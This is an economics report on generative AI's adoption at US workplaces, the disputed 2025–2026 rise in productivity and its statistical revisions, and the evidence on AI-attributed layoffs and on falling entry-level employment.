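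These estimates are rough. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that respondents choose from ranges, such as one to four hours a day. The published figure is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals those answers allow. Someone who chose that range for all five working days could have used AI for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours.

Executives seem to be lighter users. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

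Spending is even more uneven. The median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200, or 625 times as much. The top 1 percent accounts for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. An adoption rate counts a firm in either group as one user. But spending is a poor measure of changes in use when prices are falling. AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65 percent in October, while the average price per token fell by 21 percent, so the number of tokens must have risen by more than a quarter.

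Hours of human use would also miss AI agents that run overnight without a person. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such agents in Ramp's records. If agents accounted for much of AI use, it would be spread more evenly over the week, and Sunday's share of tokens would move towards one-seventh, or 14.3 percent. Instead, it fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

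This is good evidence that people still start and supervise most business use. It is weaker evidence that autonomous use isn't growing, because Sunday's share would also fall if office staff's use grew faster than agents' use. And an agent that answers customers' questions is busiest when customers are shopping, even if no employee supervises it.

### Work redesigned around AI

A firm can use AI for many hours without changing how it operates. In a supplement to its business survey, the Census Bureau found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions, according to a summary from the National Academies. Two-thirds used it only to help with existing tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones.

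The consulting firm Deloitte asked 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries whether they had redesigned jobs around AI. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 60 percent had done so to some or a moderate degree, but only 15 percent substantially or completely. At some organisations, staff worked faster with AI and then waited for the same approvals as before. Deloitte sells advice on reorganising companies, so it benefits if they believe they have more to do. But Goldman Sachs found something similar among its enthusiastic alumni. Only 18 percent of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations, which is about 15 percent of everyone surveyed.

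AI use is also limited within occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on research by Bick and colleagues, reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

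### What AI companies choose to publish

OpenAI gave its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users while it was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Even if the figure is somewhat too high, ChatGPT is clearly a mass-market product. But someone who asks for one recipe adds as much to the total as a programmer who runs agents all week. Over the year to October, the share of Ramp's business customers that paid OpenAI did not change. Both figures can be right, because Ramp's data covers only its American business customers and most ChatGPT users are outside that group.

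AI companies have data that no survey can collect, including what people ask for, how long they continue and whether they come back. In its Economic Index, Anthropic analyses how people use Claude. According to The Economist's February article in Mint, which summarised the companies' data, people at work mostly used OpenAI's models to help with writing and find information, and mostly used Claude to write code. Each company sees only its own customers, so someone who relied on Anthropic's data alone would overestimate how much of the country's AI use is programming.

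Reading the conversations doesn't always reveal the user's job either. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities found in many occupations. A request to shorten a letter could come from a nurse, a lawyer or someone writing to a landlord. The company usually can't tell whether the user sent the letter or how long they spent correcting it.

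Companies also decide which results to release. Digital Watch's *Workers report major gains from AI use* describes an OpenAI report based on data from its business customers and a survey of 9,000 workers. Heavy users saved several hours a week, and three-quarters of workers said AI let them do tasks they could not do before. Findings like these help sell subscriptions to other businesses, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish equally detailed figures on customers who cancelled. Companies have less choice about what to disclose in a securities filing. Anthropic's S-1 showed that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from customers who pay by the amount they use. That is better evidence of intensive use than any count of accounts, though it doesn't show what customers got for their money.

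### Faster than computers, but shallow

Generative AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that close to 53 percent of the population adopted it within three years of its mass-market launch. The OECD says that 60 to 75 percent of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use it at least occasionally. People who expect a break with the past can reasonably point out that a technology so many people already use needs no long rollout, and that a better model can reach all of its users overnight.

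But such comparisons are still open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that computers were expensive and chatbots are free. A fairer comparison would use the share of working hours that people spent on each technology the same number of years after its introduction.

Factory electrification allows a rough version of that test, because historians measure it by the share of power that motors supplied rather than the number of factories with motors. In 1899, about 16 years after factories first used electric motors, that share was still under 5 percent. Generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of American work hours about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. A worker who consults a chatbot during an hour depends on it much less than a machine depends on its motor, so this comparison also overstates AI's spread. Even so, AI has probably spread several times as fast as electric drive did,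 and it is now roughly where factory electrification was in 1899, when most of the rebuilding was still to come.

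## The disputed rise in US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of AI use don't measure what people produce with the time they save. Any extra output should eventually raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. In February 2026 economists began to disagree publicly about whether it already had. The answer mattered to policymakers. According to the February article from The Economist in Mint, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had predicted that AI would soon raise productivity noticeably. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was counting on an AI boom to help control inflation.

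### Two estimates from the same month

On 11 February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its count of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, took this as evidence that AI's gains had arrived, reasoning that if the economy had grown well with so few new workers, each worker must have been producing more. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. He wrote that the country was moving from the J-curve's investment phase to a "harvest phase".

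His argument also relied on gross domestic product (GDP) growing 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. That was a tracking estimate, a forecast that economists update as monthly data come in. The government's first official figure, published on 20 February, was 1.4 percent. Using that release, The Economist estimated that productivity grew about 1.9 percent in 2025, just below the long-run average.

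The forecast error could account for much of the gap. One quarter's annualised growth contributes about 25 percent of the growth over the year, so a shortfall of 2.3 points takes nearly 0.6 points off growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. It takes less than 0.2 points off growth in the annual average, because the other three quarters don't change. Fourth-quarter growth now looks even weaker, at 0.2 percent in the chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

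The first official productivity figures, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics released on 5 March in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), partly supported both sides. Productivity grew 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, close to Brynjolfsson's figure, but the annual average rose by only 2.2 percent, closer to The Economist's.

The BLS also measures less of the economy than The Economist did. Its headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. The Economist compared the whole of GDP with total hours worked. A government shutdown had lowered GDP at the end of 2025, and statisticians value most government services at the cost of providing them, so measured productivity there can hardly rise. The whole-economy figure therefore tends to be lower even when both calculations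 are correct.

### How the revisions changed the picture

Brynjolfsson was right that the jobs revision would matter. The monthly jobs figures come from a survey of employers. Once a year, the BLS adjusts them to match unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every employer. FlowingData's *Job growth revised by -911,000* (2025) quotes the agency's preliminary estimate that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 0.6 percent, three times the average size of such revisions over the previous decade. With fewer workers counted and the same output, measured productivity had to go up. But some of the overcount dated from 2024, so the revision raised that year's productivity growth too.

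| Date in 2026 | Statistic | Earlier figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Jobs added in 2025 | 584,000 | 181,000 |
| 20 February | GDP growth, fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.7% (forecast) | 1.4% |
| 5 March | Productivity growth, year to third quarter of 2025 | 1.9% | About 2.6% |
| Late March | Productivity growth, year to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 November | Productivity growth, 2025 annual average | 2.1% | 2.3% |
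| 5 November | Productivity growth, second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 25 November | GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

In January, before correcting the jobs data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the 1.9 percent shown in the third row. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported the late March figures, which were lower because output at the end of 2025 was weaker than the agency had first estimated.

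The November revisions put productivity growth for 2025 halfway between The Economist's 1.9 percent and Brynjolfsson's 2.7. They weakened the case for a take-off in 2025 further by raising the figure for 2024, so that the revised data show growth slowing in the year Brynjolfsson described as the start of the harvest. In March 2025, Marketplace (2025) had reported growth of 2.7 percent for 2024. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the revised figures as 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025.

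The data for 2026 have been just as changeable. In August, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) listed annualised growth of 0.8 percent in the first quarter and 1.4 percent in the second, and in early September Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity in Q2* (2026) described productivity gains as having "lost a bit of vigor". Two months later the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its second-quarter estimate to 2.1 percent and reported 3.6 percent for the third, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

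That figure will probably rise. On 25 November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter GDP growth by 0.9 points, which the productivity figures don't include yet. If the whole revision falls on nonfarm businesses, it adds about 1.2 points to their output growth (0.9 divided by 0.76). Productivity growth would then be about 4.8 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent for the year. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that the BLS has also cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, but this would add only about 0.05 points to the quarter's productivity growth.

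Part of the GDP revision came from prices. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if prices turn out to have risen less than they thought, estimated real output goes up even though nobody spent or produced more. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices. The official table suggests that prices overall played a smaller role, since the agency also raised growth before adjusting for inflation by 0.6 points, which leaves about 0.3 for prices. Software prices are especially hard to interpret now that vendors are adding AI. If a program costs 10 percent more because it has a new AI assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much reflects a better product.

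The agencies have repeatedly revised their figures for annual productivity growth by about half a percentage point. That is the difference between an ordinary year and a very good one, so no single quarter's data can settle the dispute.

### Data centres, imported chips and missing workers

Output per hour can rise for reasons other than people using AI, and the construction of data centres may be one. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The Economist quoted this figure but added that such calculations don't deduct imported equipment.

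The deduction for imports is large. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on chips and other equipment from abroad. National accountants add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion for imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Furman's method would count the full $10 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the national accounts capture the AI boom and describes its effect on the wider economy as still partly understood.

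The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* calls data-centre spending perhaps the most obvious thing Brynjolfsson overlooked. This is a good objection to using GDP growth as evidence for AI, but a weaker one to using productivity. Building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output, so it raises output per hour only if the people involved produce more per hour than the average worker. That may be true of American chip designers, whose products sell at a very high markup, but it is much less obvious for the electricians on the site.

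Average productivity also rises when less productive workers leave the workforce. If 1 percent of workers leave, and each was half as productive as the average, average productivity rises by about 0.5 percent even if nobody's work improves. The Economist argues that tighter immigration policy had this effect by removing workers from farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment did the same. The BLS headline figure excludes farms, so the loss of farm workers can't explain a rise in it, but the losses in construction and temporary work can.

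It is also not rare for output to grow much faster than employment. In 2025, GDP grew by 2.2 percent and employment by about 0.1 percent. The Economist found that the gap between the two growth rates had been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

### Total factor productivity

Economists try to remove the effect of investment by calculating total factor productivity. If the shares of labour and capital add up to one, the formula for total factor productivity can be rearranged as

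g_Y − g_L = g_A + a_K·(g_K − g_L)

The left side is growth in output per hour. On the right, g_A is growth in total factor productivity, and the other term is the contribution from extra equipment per worker. Suppose output per hour grows by 2 percent, capital per hour grows by 3 percent and capital's share is 0.4. Extra equipment then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth, and total factor productivity for the other 0.8.

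Even those 0.8 points may not come from better technology. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and their staff work harder, which raises output without adding to recorded capital or hours. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate this effect, mainly from changes in the length of the working week, and subtract it. In the example, if people and machines worked 0.6 percent more intensively, only 0.2 points would remain. The Economist cited the bank's research when it claimed that underlying productivity gains were close to zero.

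A result near zero is evidence against a broad improvement in how American firms operate, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Some of it may come through the equipment term, for instance when an insurer buys servers to run a model and its staff process more claims. The data-centre boom can also lower total factor productivity for a while, because imported chips add to the capital stock as soon as a company installs them but add nothing to GDP until they do useful work. The adjustment for working intensity is also an estimate, which the bank revises along with the data behind it.

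### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should be largest where people use it most. Researchers compare changes in productivity growth across industries, rather than growth itself, because software companies were improving faster than restaurants long before ChatGPT. Suppose growth goes from 3 to 4 percent in industries that use AI heavily and from 1 to 1.5 percent in the others. The estimated effect of AI is the extra half a percentage point by which growth rose in the heavy users. This estimate leaves out any benefit that all industries share, and it includes the effect of anything else that helped the heavy users.

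Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, had to use indirect methods because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In their main model, AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs that industries needed, but this finding was less robust in an alternative version. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

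The most striking industry figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose by 2.2 percent, compared with an average of 1.2 percent.

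The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers. Each produces about four times as much as the average worker, according to St. Louis Fed data, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. An extra 6 points of growth in 7 percent of the economy adds about 0.4 points to total growth, which could be nearly half of the whole economy's improvement over its average.

But the information sector also contains much of the industry that sells AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve write that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. When such a company doubles its sales with few new staff, the sector's output per worker rises, whether or not the company's customers work any faster. Technology companies also overhired during the pandemic and then cut jobs, which raises output per worker too. Before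 crediting customers' use of AI, one would want to see the same acceleration in law firms, insurers and hospitals.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, when the latest productivity figures were weak, so they did not have the November revisions. The timing of the pickup still supports their conclusion. Output per hour in the business sector grew at annual rates of 3.5, 5 and 4 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than 14 months old and few firms had reorganised around it. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, and the first three years of that faster growth came before ChatGPT.

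Their conclusion is about the past, but they think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise further over the next several years. They find that the AI boom has so far raised overall inflation by pushing up the prices of memory chips and software, the opposite of what Warsh hoped for.

### An estimate from hours of use

Another approach, which Narayanan also used, ignores national output and starts from what workers do. If h is the share of work hours in which people use AI, s is the time saved per hour of use, and r is the share of the saved time that people turn into extra output, then

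gain in output per hour ≈ h × s × r

The Economist did a calculation of this kind using the rise in AI's share of work hours from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, and gains of 15 to 30 percent from a review of studies in real workplaces. It concluded that AI had added about 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth over the past year. The table repeats the calculation and extends it to the 6.3 percent of hours that Bick and colleagues found for the second quarter of 2026. The table assumes r is 1, meaning that people waste none of the time they save.

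| Period | Change in share of hours using AI | Gain if AI saves 15% | Gain if AI saves 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 1.6 points | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 0.6 points | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| ChatGPT's release to mid-2026 | 6.3 points | 0.9% | 1.9% |

If people turn only half of the saved time into output, every gain in the table halves. The Economist considered its own estimate almost certainly too generous, both for this reason and because some AI output needs so much correction that it saves no time. Rinehart (2026) adds in Senate testimony that AI can lead people to rely on it too much or to multitask, which can lower the quality of their work. Nine out of ten senior managers in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

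By this method, AI explains less than a tenth of the 2.1 percent growth in the latest year. The method may understate AI's contribution, because it counts time saved on existing work but misses new or better products. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in which gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. These executives perceived larger gains than they could measure, so their account of where the gains come from needs some caution.

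The other weakness is that most of the studies behind the 15 to 30 percent figure tested chatbots that helped with a task, not agents that do the whole job. Suppose an hour spent supervising agents replaces ten hours of ordinary work, saving nine. If people spent just 0.5 percent of all work hours this way, output per hour could rise by 4.5 percent, more than twice the largest total in the table. A gain of that size should be visible in the official statistics unless people wasted most of the time they saved. No such gain has appeared, which suggests that this use of agents is still rare. If it spreads, the estimate could be badly out of date within a year or two.

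### Acemoglu's forecast and the replies to it

The best-known estimate of this type is a forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within a decade, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.66 percent. He then lowered the total to about 0.5 percent, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

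The formula is hard to fault as accounting, so most replies have disputed the inputs. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework with other published estimates and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of using language models. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research. Baily and colleagues think generative AI improves the process of inventing, and if they are right, an estimate based on today's tasks leaves out the largest part of the gain. They also point out that the effect on growth depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 5 percent gain adds about one point a year if spread over five years, but only a quarter of a point if spread over twenty.

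Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, workers use AI for 6.3 percent of their hours. Acemoglu expected it to affect 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years, though hours and tasks are different measures. His productivity forecast is for total factor productivity, so the time savings in the table have to be multiplied by labour's share of output, a little over half. That gives a gain of 0.5 to 1 percent so far, or half as much if people waste half of the saved time. The low end is well below his forecast of 0.66 percent, but the high end already exceeds it with most of the decade left. Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low, though his broader claim that AI's measurable effect would be modest has so far held up.

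### What would count against the J-curve

Optimists can explain all the weak evidence with the productivity J-curve, which predicts that measured productivity will lag at first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies similarly considered a minimal effect on aggregate productivity normal at an early stage, and thought the effect this decade could still be quite large. Economists at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, suggest that if today resembles the mid-1990s, the US may be in the early part of a boom that will become clear only in hindsight.

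The J-curve explanation may be right, but it can fit any growth figure because it attributes slow growth to investment and fast growth to the returns on that investment. It becomes testable when someone says in advance which firms should improve, by how much and when. Firms that redesigned their work around AI early should become more productive than similar firms that only bought subscriptions. Later, when spending on reorganisation levels off, measured productivity growth should rise in ordinary industries. In the 1990s, much of the revival came from retailers that used computers to manage their stock, not from Silicon Valley. The explanation would have failed for AI if, for example, by 2030 people used AI for a quarter of their work hours, firms had largely finished reorganising, and productivity in the industries that use AI most was growing no faster than before 2020.

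Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest had already begun is hard to reconcile with his own theory, in which the harvest should follow reorganisation. Surveys suggest that most firms have hardly started to reorganise. He did say in February that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm the trend. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or perhaps 2.4 percent after the coming revision, which is respectable but below the 2.7 percent he had estimated for 2025.

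As The Decoder points out, Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI and would benefit if they believed that the gains had arrived. His reputation is also at stake, because he helped create the theory that the data would confirm. So is Acemoglu's, because he has publicly committed to a low forecast. These interests are a reason to look closely at the quarter and baseline each of them chose, but they don't make the figures wrong, and anyone can check the figures against public data.

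Brynjolfsson has also committed himself to a test years in advance, which few people in this debate have done. He registered a bet on the website Long Bets with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who has long doubted that digital technology can match the great inventions of the past. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Neither of them can now change the measure, the period or the threshold. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he saw it as "more of a reputational bet", since the stake is only $400.

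Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet because productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year for nearly seven years. He will win unless it averages less than about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. But much of his lead came before firms used generative AI widely, and the terms don't mention AI. He could win even if AI contributed nothing, or lose to Gordon because a long recession hid real gains from it. A bet about AI itself would have to compare industries. It could be on whether, by 2029, productivity growth will have risen at least one percentage point more in the industries that use AI most than in those that use it least.

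## Layoffs and lost entry-level jobs blamed on AI

When AI saves an employer time, the employer can produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people. Output per hour rises either way, so productivity figures can't show whether anyone has lost a job. People who say AI is already reducing employment claim that companies are dismissing staff because of it and that they have stopped hiring beginners. The evidence for the second claim is better, although the first gets more headlines.

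### What the layoff counts include

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) and attributed 142,393 of them to AI (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

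The table shows how much the monthly figures vary. They come from Challenger, as reported in Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026), Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) and *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that November's count was more than 16 times October's, so the October figure is an upper limit.

| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
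|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 7% |
| October 2026 | 1,300 at most | 3% at most |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The fall in job cuts blamed on AI between May and October, and the 16-fold rise in November, do not reflect changes in AI's ability to do office work. A few large employers can dominate a month's total. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger counts cuts when companies announce them, so cuts planned over several years can all enter the total at once, even if the company never makes them.

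AI's share of the total also rose because other cuts fell by half, including a 92 percent drop in cuts announced by government bodies compared with the same months of 2025. *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that AI was the most cited reason for the year's cuts until the autumn, when economic conditions overtook it. Articles that still call AI the leading reason for layoffs in 2026 are out of date.

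American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, and the cuts they attribute to AI amount to less than 1 percent of that total. "Because of AI" can also mean several things. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) that money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. For example, a company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for a data centre is cutting jobs because of AI, even if AI does none of the work those people did.

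### Reasons to blame AI and reasons to keep quiet

Crediting AI makes layoffs look like progress, while blaming weak demand or overhiring means admitting to investors that sales are disappointing or that the company made a mistake. Exaggerating AI's role in this way is a form of AI washing. Investors can reward a connection to AI heavily. CBS News reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced a move into AI. Technology companies also had overhiring to explain, since Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) attributes their job losses partly to "over-hiring over the last decade".

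Other employers have reasons to hide AI's role. Some customers may leave if they learn that software has replaced the support staff, and employees are less likely to help improve a system they expect to replace them. Employers can also cut jobs without announcing it by not replacing people who leave. Challenger's count could therefore include many layoffs that AI did not cause and miss many jobs that AI eliminated.

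Amazon has explained the same layoffs both with and without AI. In October 2025 it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in a message that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed the layers of management Amazon had added as it grew. Jassy had reason to calm the remaining staff, so his denial isn't conclusive either.

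In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and let the workers keep them.

The Swedish payments company Klarna had a better case. It said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its revenue kept growing while its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. But in 2025 its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people to talk to customers again, so AI had not fully replaced its customer service staff.

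Similar checks will be possible for Block, Snap and Atlassian, which have announced large AI-related layoffs in 2026. If AI is doing the work, they should be able to keep growing for a year or two without readvertising the jobs or paying contractors to do them. Some doubt is reasonable, because Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed.

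Employers have less to gain from exaggerating in a central bank's survey than in front of investors. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports on such a survey of firms in and around New York City. Of the service firms using AI, 4 percent had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year before. No manufacturers had. Fortune (2025) reported that 13 percent of such service firms expected AI layoffs in 2025, a much larger share than later reported them. However, a few very large employers among the 4 percent could account for many dismissals.

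The same survey found a larger effect on hiring. About 15 percent of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, though 13 percent had hired more.

### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP rather than relying on employers' explanations. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and compare employment in each group by age.

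Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. The study's headline figure is the shortfall between the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs, but it has not fallen by 19 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment across all ages rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

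By the study's current method, the gap has grown by four points since July 2025, when it was 15 percent. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 percent and then 16 percent, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for events at each firm. Comparing the current figure with the original 13 percent would wrongly suggest that the gap grew by six points in a year.

The gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. A company that cuts its graduate hiring from 50 a year to 30 may never appear in Challenger's count.

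### How researchers score exposure

The main score that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. It starts from a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

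where E1 is the share of tasks for which a language model alone would be enough, and E2 is the share that would also need extra software. If a job has 20 tasks, of which 8 are in the first category and 6 in the second, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55.

The score describes what AI could do, as rated by a model that is now old. It doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI for the job, and a high score doesn't mean the job will disappear. If AI halves the cost of a program and customers then buy three times as many, employers will need more programmers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* found little correlation between exposure scores and how much people in each occupation used Claude, though Claude's users do an unusual amount of programming.

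Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results with five other exposure scores. They also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand Claude a whole task or work on it with Claude. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, but did not follow that pattern where people mainly work with Claude. Among workers over 40, collaborative use was associated with slightly faster job growth. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because there is no obvious reason higher interest rates would affect one kind of occupation more than the other.

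### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, which hurts beginners first because they don't have jobs yet, so higher rates could explain the loss of entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered this objection in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and the August version of their study tests it directly. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. After accounting for this sensitivity, the study finds that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, the same as without the adjustment. But its measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries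 that make goods, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 increases on office jobs.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the longer decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and came before ChatGPT. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level. This is a good argument against the boom as the whole explanation, because the end of a boom should only return employment to its earlier level. Still, something other than ChatGPT was already reducing these jobs in 2021 and 2022, and it may have continued after ChatGPT appeared.

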